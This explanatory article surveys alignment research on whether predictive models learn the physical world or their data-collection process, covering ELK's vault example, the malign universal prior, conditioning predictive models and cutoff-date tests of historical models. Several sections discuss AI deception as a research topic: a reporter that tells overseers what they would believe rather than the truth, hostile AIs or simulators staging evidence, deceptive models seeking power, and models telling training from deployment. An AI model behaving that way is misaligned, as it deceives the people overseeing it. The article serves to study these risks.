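# Whether predictive models learn the physical world or the data-collection process

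## Predictors that see the world only through sensors, up to 2022

A predictive model, or predictor, is trained only to estimate what observation or piece of text is likely to come next. It learns about rain, prices or people only through a process that turns events into data, and the same data usually fit more than one explanation of how they were produced. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, care which explanation a model learns because the explanations can give different predictions in situations the training data never covered.

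Suppose a company trains a model on twenty years of hourly weather reports from a few hundred stations. The model could learn how the weather behaves, including pressure, wind and how a cold front crosses a region. It could also learn what the stations report, which is nearly the same thing as long as the instruments work. If one station's thermometer sticks at 14 °C while the air around it falls to −3 °C, the next report will still contain 14 °C. A model of the reports predicts this correctly, while a model of the weather predicts −3 °C.

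If the archive has no faulty readings, a model of the weather and a model of the thermometer reports fit it equally well. If it has many, the best predictor needs to model both the weather and how thermometers fail. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that any good predictor has to model the world and also the "camera", their word for whatever process turns the state of the world into the data the predictor sees. For a language model, that process runs from writing and publishing to scraping and filtering. Since a strong model will learn some of both, the harder question is which camera it has learned, and what it predicts when something odd happens in the process that produces the data.

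### Training, hidden states and conditioning

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, they run a very large body of text through a neural network, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and adjust the network's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The text includes nothing written after a date called the training cutoff. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as sample conversations with a helpful assistant. The view of a language model as a predictor fits pre-training best, and Hubinger and colleagues are unsure how well it describes a model after fine-tuning on human ratings.

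In pre-training, developers grade the model only on predicting the next token, but knowledge of the world still improves its predictions. For example, a cold front over open sea, where there are no weather stations, won't appear in any report, but a model that infers the front will better predict tomorrow's reports from the coast. The front is a hidden state, which is a fact about the world that the predictor never observes but can infer from its data.

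Conditioning means giving the predictor some observations, usually as a prompt, and asking what would follow if they were real. An ideal predictor works back from the observations to the hidden states that could have produced them, and then forward again:

P(next | seen) = Σₕ P(next | h, seen) × P(h | seen)

Here h ranges over the possible hidden states, which include the condition of the instruments. Suppose a fault opens a sudden 17-degree gap between a station and its neighbours once in ten thousand hours, and real weather does so once in ten million. After such a gap, the ideal predictor treats a fault as a thousand times more likely than real weather and forecasts another reading of 14. Later events can also be evidence about earlier states. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, news that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow is strong evidence that the treasure was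 already there yesterday. They offer this account as a way to think about predictors, and do not expect to find the sum literally written inside a network.

### The diamond in the vault

A forecast of 14 does no harm if people only want to know what the next report will be, but problems arise when they use a predictor to choose actions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines these problems using an imaginary vault.

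A camera watches a diamond in a vault, and an AI system operates the vault's defences. Engineers train a predictor that takes the opening of a video and a plan of action, and forecasts the rest of the video. A planning program then tries many plans and picks one whose forecast still shows the diamond at the end. Suppose that under one plan the diamond stays where it is, and under another a thief takes it and leaves a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera. The forecast frames are the same for both plans, so the planning program ranks them equally, even though only the first keeps the diamond safe.

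A good predictor's hidden states differ between the plans. It has to keep track of the screen, since the picture would change if the screen fell over. So the information people want is somewhere in the network. To extract it, the engineers attach a second component, a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train the reporter on cases that people have watched and labelled.

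Christiano and colleagues worried that this training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator looks up the predictor's hidden state and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as the answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
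| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty vault | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a screen | A diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, where the label is wrong. Both get a perfect score if the engineers keep such cases out of the training set, but the human simulator scores higher if a few slip in. The labels are also a kind of camera data, since they record what a person concluded from the video, and the human simulator models that recording process. More labels of the same kind cannot push training towards the translator. Extra sensors help against clumsy thieves, but a thief who can fool one camera may be able to fool the others too.

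Training may not settle on the translator, even if it seems the more natural of the two. ARC gave reasons for this doubt in the rules of a contest it ran in early 2022, which offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed solutions. The predictor's picture of the vault may be far larger than any human picture of it and organised around different concepts. Translating between them could then take a long, slow computation, while imitating a human viewer requires only the smaller, human picture. A training process that favours simple or fast solutions would therefore favour the simulator. ARC suspected that better data alone could not solve the problem, and that the training signal would have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its answers.

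This is worst-case reasoning, and ARC acknowledged that the bad situations "may or may not come up in practice". The vault example shows that a reporter can pass every test its makers are able to grade and still be wrong about the diamond. How often real networks fail this way is an empirical question, which researchers later studied in experiments with tampered sensors.

### What it costs to say where the data come from

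The general problem of predicting a stream of data from an unknown source has an older mathematical treatment. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue, traces it to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s and describes it as Bayesian updating on a mixture of all computable probability distributions. The simplest version starts with every computer program that could have produced the stream and gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. These starting weights make up the universal prior. The method then discards programs whose output contradicts the data so far and predicts the next bit by combining the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights. No computer can carry out the whole procedure, since there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce another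 bit, so theorists use it as an ideal.

A program that simulates the physical world does not, on that account alone, predict any data. It also needs a part that picks one sensor's readings out of everything that goes on in the simulated world. The length that counts is therefore

L(world) + L(camera given world)

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, used separate programs to generate the universe and to extract the observations from it. Hutter took an ordinary video camera as the observer to avoid involving human psychology. Hutter's rule is to choose the pair of programs with the smallest total length among those that reproduce the past observations exactly.

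Leaving out the second term has absurd results. Writing the whole numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), produces a sequence that contains every finite string of digits, including a complete digital record of our universe. A few lines of code can print this sequence, so it is an extremely short theory of the world, and in a sense a perfect one. But it predicts nothing until someone specifies where in the sequence we are, and that address is as long as the record itself.

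Specifying an observer's location takes far fewer bits in an ordinary universe. Hutter puts the number of stars that have ever existed at about 3 × 10²², so singling out the Sun takes about 75 bits. Picking the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking one person from seven billion takes another 33, for a total of 111 bits. Hutter also guessed that a program for known physics would fill some 20,000 bytes, or perhaps a tenth of that if written as tightly as possible, which is still about 16,000 bits. The location adds less than 1% to that length, but it changes the probability by a factor of 2^111, or about 2.6 × 10³³. The 111 bits identify only the person and don't include a description of how an eye or a lens turns a scene into a signal.

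Shortening one of the two terms can lengthen the other. Astronomical tables from 1600 record the planets as seen from the Earth. The Earth-centred model describes those tables more or less directly, so its camera part is short. The Sun-centred model has simpler orbits but needs an extra change of coordinates to turn them into the view from Earth. Hutter notes that if both models were perfect, the Sun-centred one would be preferred only if the reduction in its world part were larger than the increase in its camera part. Where theories make errors, Hutter adds the length of a list of corrections to the total. The same method applies to the stuck thermometer. "Weather plus a faithful thermometer" is the shorter hypothesis, and before the fault nothing in the data justifies a longer one. Once the thermometer sticks, the faithful-thermometer hypothesis needs a correction for every wrong reading,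 and after enough hours "weather plus a thermometer that stuck in January" has the shorter total length.

### Agents inside the hypotheses

Those 111 bits matter because a rival hypothesis might not need them. Paul Christiano, later the first author of the vault report, argued in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, that some rivals would be harmful as well as wrong. Suppose people build a camera, feed its bits to a Solomonoff predictor and base important decisions on the forecasts. The hypothesis they have in mind, our physics plus this particular camera, takes many bits to specify. The predictor's mixture also contains very short programs that simulate other, simpler universes. Christiano guessed that an idealised computer with only two to four internal states could generate a world rich enough for life. A program's weight in the mixture depends on its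 length and not on its running time, so such a world can run long enough for a civilisation to appear and spread.

Some of its members might work out that their universe is a short program that a Solomonoff predictor somewhere weights heavily. They could then look for the places in their world that a short read-out rule would be most likely to read, and write there a copy of the data they expect the predictor to receive. As long as the copy matches, their program keeps its weight while others drop out. They could then write something false when a forecast matters to them. Christiano thought this part of the mixture might hold more than a millionth or a billionth of the total weight, a penalty of 20 to 30 bits. The argument's strength comes from the gap between this figure and Hutter's, though both are rough guesses.

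The agents also face a location problem, since they cannot tell from inside their world which part of it, if any, the program reads out. This was Cohen's main objection in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021). Christiano answered in the comments that they need not know. They can guess, write to many places at once, and still do better than a camera whose builders never tried to make it easy to find. Even if they try with a probability of only 1 per cent, they lose just 7 bits. Christiano was less sure that any advanced civilisation would bother.

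A more damaging objection, to my mind the reader's natural one as well, concerns computation.

In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out that the agents live in a computable world, while the universal prior is uncomputable. Although the agents have influence over the universal prior, they cannot run it or simulate anyone who does. They can at most simulate people who use a workable approximation. But people who need answers on time would choose an approximation that favours fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe before its inhabitants write a single bit is extremely slow. The agents would therefore have next to no influence over the predictors they can simulate.

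In the comments, nostalgebraist added that the gap between computable and uncomputable is too wide to treat as a small error. One commenter replied that rough knowledge may be enough, since a chess program plays decent moves even if it assumes that play far down the line is random. Commenters on both sides said that a formal model would help. For neural networks, the point about speed seems hard to refute, because a network does a limited amount of computation on each token, too little to simulate a civilisation. Even without such a simulation, though, a predictor that weighs the many possible sources of its data may favour one other than a real sensor on Earth. Hubinger and colleagues extended that worry to language models, using the term "anthropic capture" for a predictor that comes to treat its data as the output of a simulation.

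## The question posed in 2023, and why unusual prompts make it matter

In February 2023 Hubinger and colleagues proposed a way to use strong predictors without reading their hidden states, which the engineers in the vault example must do. People would prompt a language model with the opening of a document they want, such as a careful piece of alignment research, and the model would continue it as human researchers probably would have. This is only safe if people know what the model is predicting, so much of the paper is about what a good predictor would infer from a strange prompt.

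Hubinger and colleagues think a strong language model represents both the world and the camera that turns it into training text. They find it implausible that a strong model could get by with less, for instance by modelling one author at a time, because what people write depends on their surroundings. For example, knowing what a minister just announced helps predict a reporter's next sentence. They expect a model to represent an author's immediate surroundings in detail and distant events more roughly. They draw this as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. Hubinger told a commenter that the network is only a conceptual aid.

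### Conditions on what the camera shows

A prompt gives the predictor only a text that supposedly appeared in its data. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional, because it sets a condition on what appears in the data rather than on what is true in the world. Someone who wants to know what would follow a real ceasefire can type "New York Times" above an article announcing one, but anybody can put those words on a web page. If developers labelled every training document with its web address and date, a prompt could specify the newspaper's own site. That would be stronger evidence, but labels are also data, and people can fake them or get them wrong.

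The paper includes a small demonstration with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time. Hubinger and colleagues gave it the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and had it pick the most probable token at each step. The model's continuation began with a statement that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the same heading, the model wrote an essay claiming to present a full solution. The longer heading changed what sort of document the model was predicting. It's hard to tell whether the essay was also the model's best attempt at the problem. The result is harder still to interpret because OpenAI had fine-tuned the model.

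### Two ways to extend the camera

Hubinger and colleagues compare two kinds of predictor that could fit the same training data.

One kind of predictive model has a fixed physical "camera", or data-collection process. The paper's example is a model that predicts "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". Such a model may be uncertain about details, such as the month scraping stopped, but it assigns probability only to physical data-collection processes that exist in the world today. The other kind is a general inductor, which treats the source of its data as unknown. It spreads its probability over many possible sources, potentially every computable data-generating process, and updates by Bayes' rule, as Solomonoff induction does.

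The paper makes the contrast in words, but a formula shows how little separates the two:

P(next | past) = Σ P(next | w, c, past) × P(w, c | past)

The sum runs over worlds w and cameras c. For the general inductor, c can be any possible source, while for the fixed physical camera it is limited to a short list of real sources, and all others have probability zero.

The choice matters even for a document's date. If the camera has a strict end in 2022, someone must have written a document dated 2050 in 2022 or earlier, so it is probably fiction. If the camera includes later rounds of scraping, the document could really be from 2050. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that the models of the time mostly worked as if the camera had a strict end, based partly on an informal test with dated news articles.

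### An article that looks like a prompt

Suppose a user prompts a model with a news article reporting that two students cured Alzheimer's disease over a weekend. The article could be a true report, fiction from a website, or text that a user typed into a language model. Each origin's joint weight is the probability of that origin multiplied by the probability that it would produce this exact article. The weights below are invented.

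| Origin of the article | Joint weight (invented) | Fixed camera that excludes prompts | General inductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| True report | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 0.1% |
| Fiction | 10⁻⁴ | 99% | 9% |
| A user's prompt | 10⁻³ | 0 | 91% |

Each percentage is a weight divided by the total weight of the origins that the model considers. That total is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ for the fixed camera and 1.101 × 10⁻³ for the general inductor. The model with the fixed camera would mostly continue the article as a story. The general inductor would mostly continue it with whatever users type after pasting in such an article, perhaps a request for a summary. Neither model would tell the user what would happen after a real cure, which is what the user wanted to know.

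Hubinger and colleagues describe the second failure as a model treating its observations as prompts. One remedy is to make prompts look like ordinary data, for example by adding realistic dates and addresses, or by training a second model to reject any prompt it can distinguish from real text. They doubt this can work against a strong predictor, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. RSA-2048, for example, is a published 617-digit number. Anyone can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, but finding the factors is far harder, so someone forging a document from the future could not supply them. The forger could leave them out, but the omission might reveal the forgery.

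The other remedy is a model that can represent that someone is prompting it but still predicts what its camera would show if the text were real. Hubinger and colleagues think this is at least plausible, and more so with a fixed camera. They also expect companies to work on the problem for commercial reasons, since a model that only extends its users' prompts is not very useful.

Even a fixed camera could produce the outcome in the table's third row, because people publish prompts and scrapers collect them. A model that predicts what appears on certain websites could therefore predict that the article is most likely part of a database of prompts on one of those sites. To prevent this, developers would have to remove prompts from the training data or add details to the prompt that make such a database an unlikely source.

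### When the evidence favours a simulation

The obvious way to deal with fiction is to add observations. The user could include follow-up coverage from several days other than April 1, technical analyses by other scientists, and cryptographically signed statements from people who had checked the cure. Hubinger and colleagues think fiction is unlikely to be a severe problem in the long run because people can keep adding such evidence.

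Suppose the user adds enough detail to rule out both fiction and prompts. A true report accompanied by exactly these details is also much less likely than a true report alone, so suppose its weight falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹². Another possible origin, with a weight of 10⁻⁹ (again an invented number), is a simulation whose operators want the model to see this material. Before the new evidence, this origin made up about a millionth of the general inductor's total and hardly affected the prediction. Afterward, it outweighs the true report by 1,000 to 1. The model with the fixed camera does not include the simulation as a possibility, so the true report is the only one of these origins left, however small its weight.

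The extra evidence did not reduce the simulation's weight because the operators could supply all of it. Hubinger and colleagues make a parallel argument about a hostile AI that stages evidence in the real world. If the AI knows what people will condition on, it can arrange for the world to match, which makes the observations almost certain under that hypothesis. Even if only one simulation in a hundred would show this material, the simulation's weight would be 10⁻¹¹, still ten times that of the true report.

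This problem, called anthropic capture, can occur without a strange prompt if the model gives simulations a high probability from the start, for instance because a future AI might run many of them to influence the predictor. A strange prompt can also cause it, as in the example. In both cases the model predicts what the simulators would show next, which could be almost anything, including a sudden change to the simulated world. Conditioning cannot solve the problem, because whatever people put in the prompt could also appear in a simulation.

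The simulation's weight also limits how unlikely a usable condition can be. If that weight is 10⁻⁹, any condition with a real-world probability much lower than that will mostly produce predictions of what the simulators would show. The paper considers asking about worlds in which a random number generator has told people to ignore the predictor's output, so that the prediction cannot affect what happens. Such chance events can reach the limit quickly, since the probability of just thirty fair coin flips landing in a specified order is about one in a billion.

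Some of these limits remain even with a fixed camera. A powerful AI that already existed in the physical world could also fake observations, and the model would be correct to assign that some probability. Hubinger and colleagues think people could lower this probability by training only on older data, from a time when such an AI was less likely to exist. They see no similar way to deal with simulations.

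The simulation hypothesis doesn't improve a network's training score, so one hope is that the network won't use any capacity on it. Hubinger and colleagues answer that a network that learned a very general search over explanations would include simulations as a side effect. A model might also consider the hypothesis and reject it on principle, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail. Hubinger and colleagues think this would require something closer to an agent, a system that chooses its outputs to bring about some result, which their approach is meant to avoid.

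How much this matters in practice depends on the weight given to simulations, which the paper does not estimate. A weight of 10⁻⁹ would make many useful prompts unusable, while a weight of 10⁻⁴⁰ would rarely cause problems.

### Which camera is simplest to learn

If a fixed physical camera is much safer, it matters whether training would produce a model with one. Hubinger and colleagues approach this question through description length. They assume the model already has a good picture of the world, and ask how much more information it must store to make predictions.

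How the data was collected is a fact about the world, so a good model will represent it anyway. The model also needs a rule for new cases, including situations in which several data streams fit or nobody is left to collect data. The general inductor may have the shortest rule, which is to infer from the input which data stream it probably belongs to. A model with a fixed physical camera must also store a way to distinguish physical cameras from simulated ones, which takes extra bits.

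A deceptive model, meaning one that predicts well during training only because doing so serves some other long-term goal, might be simpler still than the fixed camera. It wouldn't need to store a rule for extending the camera, because it could work out in each new situation which predictions would gain it the most power. It would need a description of its own goal, which Hubinger and colleagues treat as another kind of camera. For example, a model whose goal was to make paperclips would have to track the number of paperclips in the world. They argue that whether training favours honest prediction or deception depends largely on which of these cameras takes fewer bits to describe.

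They are still fairly optimistic about pre-training, because prediction is a simple goal for a model that already knows the world. "Satisfy human preferences" would take many more bits to specify. To improve the odds further, they suggest collecting data as simply as possible, so that the correct camera has a short description. For example, taking every page from a fixed list of sites between two dates would be simpler than a crawl that passes through a dozen filters. Developers could also train a separate, smaller model of the camera and place it on top of the main predictor. Training the smaller model with a strong preference for fast computation would make it unlikely to become a general inductor.

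All of this assumes that training favours short descriptions and that bits are a fair measure of how easily a network learns something. The paper does not rely heavily on the ranking. Its authors are "quite uncertain" how models turn knowledge of the world into predictions, and they expect interpretability research, which examines a network's internal workings, to answer the question where theory cannot.

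### Cleaning the data

Developers could also try to shape the camera, the data-collection process a model learns, by choosing what to leave out of the training data. Hubinger and colleagues worry about models that predict the writing of other AI systems, since a prompt that asks for work beyond human ability makes an AI the likelier author. In their chess analogy, an exceptionally strong game in 1990 was most likely played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. If developers removed all AI-written text from the training data but kept what people write about AI, a model might learn a camera that records a world with AIs in it but never records their output. The model would then attribute even a brilliant document to a human.

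They raise three objections. The removal has to be close to perfect, because a single AI-written page is inconsistent with the rule "never predict AI text". Nobody knows how to control which rule a model learns from the cleaned data. And a superintelligent AI could get around the rule by manipulating people into writing what it wants. They consider this last objection perhaps the most serious. The proposal also conflicts with the advice to keep data collection simple, since a filter that reliably separates human from AI text would make the correct camera longer to describe.

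Hubinger and colleagues had argued that pre-training gives a model little reason to develop situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and how it fits into the world. Jacob Pfau, commenting on the paper's forum version, thought this conflicted with their worry about anthropic reasoning. He expected more careful data cleaning to make situational awareness more useful for prediction, which he saw as a further drawback.

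Pfau's post *Early situational awareness and its implications, a story* (2023) describes how a model could predict text using information about how its training data was prepared. Suppose developers remove duplicates by deleting any passage that repeats 50 tokens in a row from another passage. Two passages can still share 49 tokens if they differ on the next one. Normally, a model that has memorised the first passage should expect the same ending when those 49 tokens come up again, but in the cleaned data that ending is the one token that cannot follow. If the training text also includes descriptions of the cleaning procedure, the model could retrieve them and shift its probability to other tokens. If the first passage ended with the correct opening year of a bridge, the model would now predict better by giving that year less probability, because of how the data was cleaned rather than anything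 about the bridge.

The same knowledge could help a model distinguish training from use. An exact repeat of 50 tokens never occurs in the cleaned data, so text that contains one probably comes from somewhere else. A general inductor could treat the repeat as evidence that the text is a prompt.

Pfau did not expect the story's assumptions ever to hold exactly, and noted that the incentive might disappear if training examples were drawn independently from a single distribution. A commenter on the post thought that in such a simple case, a network would be more likely to learn to avoid repeats directly, without using any description of the procedure.

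In reply to Pfau's challenge, Hubinger said that situational awareness does help in pre-training, but less than in settings where a model acts directly in the world, such as reinforcement learning. Hubinger also pointed to a footnote in the paper that lists ways situational awareness could improve next-token prediction, the first of which is modeling the data curation process. So the two disagreed mainly about the size of the effect. Even a large effect would not settle which camera a model learns, because detailed knowledge of how developers filter text would help both a general inductor and a model with a fixed camera.

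### The open problems

The paper's list of open problems includes two research questions on this subject. The first is how models represent their cameras. Hubinger and colleagues suggest testing how a model's output changes when it is told that the internet has been destroyed, that the data-collection process has been corrupted or that the model itself no longer exists. A model that predicts certain websites from 2015 to 2022 should have great difficulty accounting for a document written after the end of the internet, and would probably treat it as fiction. A general inductor could shift probability to another source, such as a private archive or a user's prompt. The results are hard to interpret because the model receives the news of the destruction as text, which either kind of model might simply continue as a story.

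The second question is how to ensure that a model learns a physical camera, and how to tell whether it has. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that interpretability tools might distinguish a general inductor from a model with a physical camera. They also ask whether there are theoretical reasons to expect one to be simpler than the other.

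## Tests with dates and events outside the training data, 2023 to 2026

One test gives a model a date later than anything in its training data, such as a newspaper heading from 2031 when the data end in 2022. This is simpler than telling the model that the internet has been destroyed. The model might predict how the world will change and write what the paper would print in 2031, or it might write what somebody in 2022 would have put under such a heading. Hubinger and colleagues call the second case simulating a "counterfactual present". The two are hard to tell apart because both articles must draw on what people knew in 2022.

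In an informal trial, they gave text-davinci-002, a then-current OpenAI model, newspaper excerpts under various dates and asked it to judge whether each was authentic. The model often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 that it had accepted under an earlier date, even when nothing in the text pointed to a particular year. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a story about Democrats winning midterm elections when it was dated to years without midterms, and one about snowy weather in New York dated to July.

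A model that accepts an article describing snow in July is not very sensitive to dates, so its rejections are weak evidence about whether it had learned when its training data ended. Also, when asked to judge an article, a model predicts the reply that would follow such a question, which may differ from how it would continue the article. Hubinger and colleagues ended up only weakly believing that the model treated text about the future as fiction. They removed an earlier example that used a future date to get better alignment research, because further tests left them unsure that the date had any effect.

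They thought developers could train a model to predict the future properly by feeding it text in order of date, so that it always predicts later text from earlier text. But most of these predictions would reach only a very short time ahead, and a model trained to predict the next minute of news may not be able to predict the next decade.

### Does a model know where its data end?

The fact that training data stops at a fixed date is only useful to a model that can estimate the date. Chatbots often give the wrong one. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, wrote 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could reliably have answered in advance, and looked for the date at which each model's answers got sharply worse. For Grok-4, this was late 2024, consistent with the cutoff of November 2024 declared by its developer, xAI, but the model gave its cutoff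 as November 2023. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before its answers got worse and nearly three before the cutoff OpenAI had declared.

Some models' knowledge does not end at a single date. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on events from February 2023 onward and worse again from December 2024, perhaps because its developers added a smaller amount of newer text late in training. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made GPT-OSS-120B too cautious about its cutoff, or that the model is bad at assessing its own knowledge. The training data may also make cutoffs less clear. People keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the data contains less about the last months before a cutoff, and those months can be mistaken for months after it.

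A network's activations can contain information about timing that doesn't appear in its output. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a language model in six stages on different sets of named entities, then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on its internal activations. A probe could distinguish entities in the first stage from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, including entities left out of the probe's own training. The activations recorded the order of training, which would match the order of calendar dates only if developers trained the model on text in date order, as in the proposal above.

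### Models that stop in 1913 and 1930

Researchers have very little later history on which to test a model with a 2024 cutoff. They can instead train a model only on old text, which leaves about a century of real events that the model should know nothing about.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it books from Harvard's library. Both groups measured how improbable descriptions of historical events were under their models.

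The unit is bits per byte. A model gives the whole description some probability, and each halving of that probability counts as one bit:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(description) / length of description in bytes

Dividing by length makes short and long descriptions comparable. The same idea had already worked on ordinary models in *Dated Data* (2024). Cheng and colleagues scored New York Times articles month by month, using models whose last web scrape was from early 2020, and articles published from around that time were less predictable.

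Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries. They put each event's description and year into a fixed sentence asking what the model thinks of the event, and scored only the description and the year.

| Model | Data end | Bits per byte, events before the end | Bits per byte, events after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 |
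| GPT-1900 (base) | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 |
| TypewriterLM (base) | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| talkie (base) | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 |

For talkie, a 100-byte description of an event has a surprise of about 114 bits if the event is from before 1931 and about 160 bits if it is from afterwards, which makes the later description roughly a hundred trillion times less probable. Surprise increases gradually, and in the tests by Luo and colleagues it starts to climb shortly before the cutoff. Levine and colleagues ran nearly 5,000 events from a New York Times feature through talkie and found that surprise rose most steeply for events from the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off.

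These curves show that the models contain much less information about events after their training data end. This is a useful check on the data, but it falls short of showing what the models learned about the data-collection process.

Part of the rise may come from wording. All 2,344 descriptions, including those of events in 1750, are written in modern Wikipedia prose, so unfamiliar style raises the scores on both sides of the cutoff and can't explain the whole difference. But descriptions of later events also contain more names and words that didn't exist before the cutoff. A model whose training data didn't include the word "Sputnik" will give that word a low probability, even if it gives a high probability to space travel. Luo and colleagues also tested a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose scores stay roughly flat from 1700 onwards. This shows that 20th-century events are not harder to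 predict for a model trained on text about them, but that text also contained the new words, so the result can't separate the effect of unfamiliar words from that of unfamiliar events.

Another of their experiments shows how much style can affect accuracy. They had Claude rewrite 2,048 questions from a multiple-choice test, in which a model picks the sensible ending for an everyday scene, as if they had been written in an earlier century. For example, cookies became biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the modern model Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

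Leaks of later text into the training data have the opposite effect, making later events less surprising than they should be. An earlier, smaller version of talkie generated text that identified Franklin Roosevelt as the US president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version reproduces some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM gave 1918 as the year of Czechoslovakia's founding, and Luo and colleagues identified a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882, as the probable source. The library can date a volume by the year its series began, so later volumes passed a filter with a 1913 cutoff. An early version of TypewriterLM produced information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a congressional journal that began in 1789.

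It is hard to determine how much leaked. In a separate quiz on 1,744 of the events, the chat version of talkie gave the right year and at least one other correct detail for 34.5% of events before its cutoff and almost none after it. Under a looser standard that didn't require the year, it scored 0.9% on later events. TypewriterLM got so few of the earlier events right (6.2% at best) that its failure on later ones is only weak evidence against leakage.

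Even with perfect data, a good forecast can come with high surprise. Someone in 1930 might have put the chance of another European war within ten years at one in three. That would have been a good forecast, but the same person might have given almost no probability to a sentence naming the countries, the year and the first place attacked. Surprise should rise on text about later events whether a model has learned the physical world or the data-collection process. A model that projects the world forward from 1930 will assign low probability to most of what happened, and so will a model that writes only what people in 1930 wrote about the future.

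The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answer to a question about 2026 described a Europe of a billion people, railways across the continent and steamships that take ten days from London to New York. Ten days would have been slow even in 1930, when the fastest liners crossed the Atlantic in about five. The answer reads like a 19th-century article about the future, as one would expect from a model that predicts what its sources would contain under such a heading. Its answer to a question about a second world war called one unlikely, but named China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as places where trouble might start. That sounds more like a real forecast from 1930, although newspapers of the time would already have contained such forecasts.

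Both answers come from the chat version. Levine and colleagues fine-tuned it on etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and similar books, then used Claude to grade its replies. They acknowledge that the grading brought in modern habits. They have published the base model, so others could give it the same headings and compare the answers.

### What the scanners left behind

The clearest evidence that a model can learn the data-collection process is a phrase that no author in the corpus wrote. Hayk Grigorian and Hamed Yaghoobian trained a model on London texts from 1800 to 1875, and Luo and colleagues report that it still produces the words "Digitized by Google". Google's scanning project stamped this notice on the pages, and software then read it as part of the book. The model therefore learned to predict the text of the scanned files, including words that did not come from Victorian London.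 Predicting the notice is like predicting another reading of 14 °C from a thermometer that has stuck.

The phrase shows that the data-collection process shaped the model's predictions, but not that the model represents the process itself. A network can learn to print a common string of words without representing Google, a scanner or a library, just as it learns that "Yours" often comes before "faithfully". Both a fixed camera and a general inductor would reproduce the phrase.

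Software that turns scanned pages into text makes many mistakes on old print, and a predictive model has to learn the mistakes along with the language. When Levine and colleagues trained models on machine-read copies of old texts, the models achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computing on copies typed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription systems make fewer errors, but they sometimes insert modern facts into the old text, which is worse for these tests because an inserted fact is harder to notice than a misspelled word.

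Luo and colleagues removed ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses from TypewriterLM's training data. This makes it a better historical model but less useful for testing whether models learn the data-collection process. To test that, someone could leave in a known set of stamps and check when the model predicts them.

### Asking for 1884

Modern models are trained on text from many periods, so another test is to name a year and check whether the model's writing fits it. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) draws 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question comes with a short description of the source the model should answer as, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. For free answers of a sentence or more, one classifier estimates the date of the writing, and another predicts whether it is authentic historical text or a language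 model's imitation. A score of 100 would mean that the classifier rated the answers no worse than genuine passages.

| Model | Fits the date (0–100) | Error in years | Looks authentic (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.8 | 105.2 too late | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 19.6 | 79.1 too late | 5.7 |
| talkie (base) | 54.4 | 30.2 too late | 32.6 |
| talkie (chat version) | 87.7 | 12.6 too late | 32.1 |
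| GPT-4.1, further fine-tuned | 98.9 | 2.9 too late | 88.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.3 | 4.0 too late | 23.7 |

In two years, the best general models' error in the date fell from most of a century to a few years. The models use the descriptions they are given. When Underwood and colleagues shuffled the descriptions so that GPT-5.4 got the wrong one for each question, its score on writing tasks dropped from 68.0 to 54.3. The models' remaining fault is that they exaggerate, using too many "thees" and "thous" and making female characters too pious.

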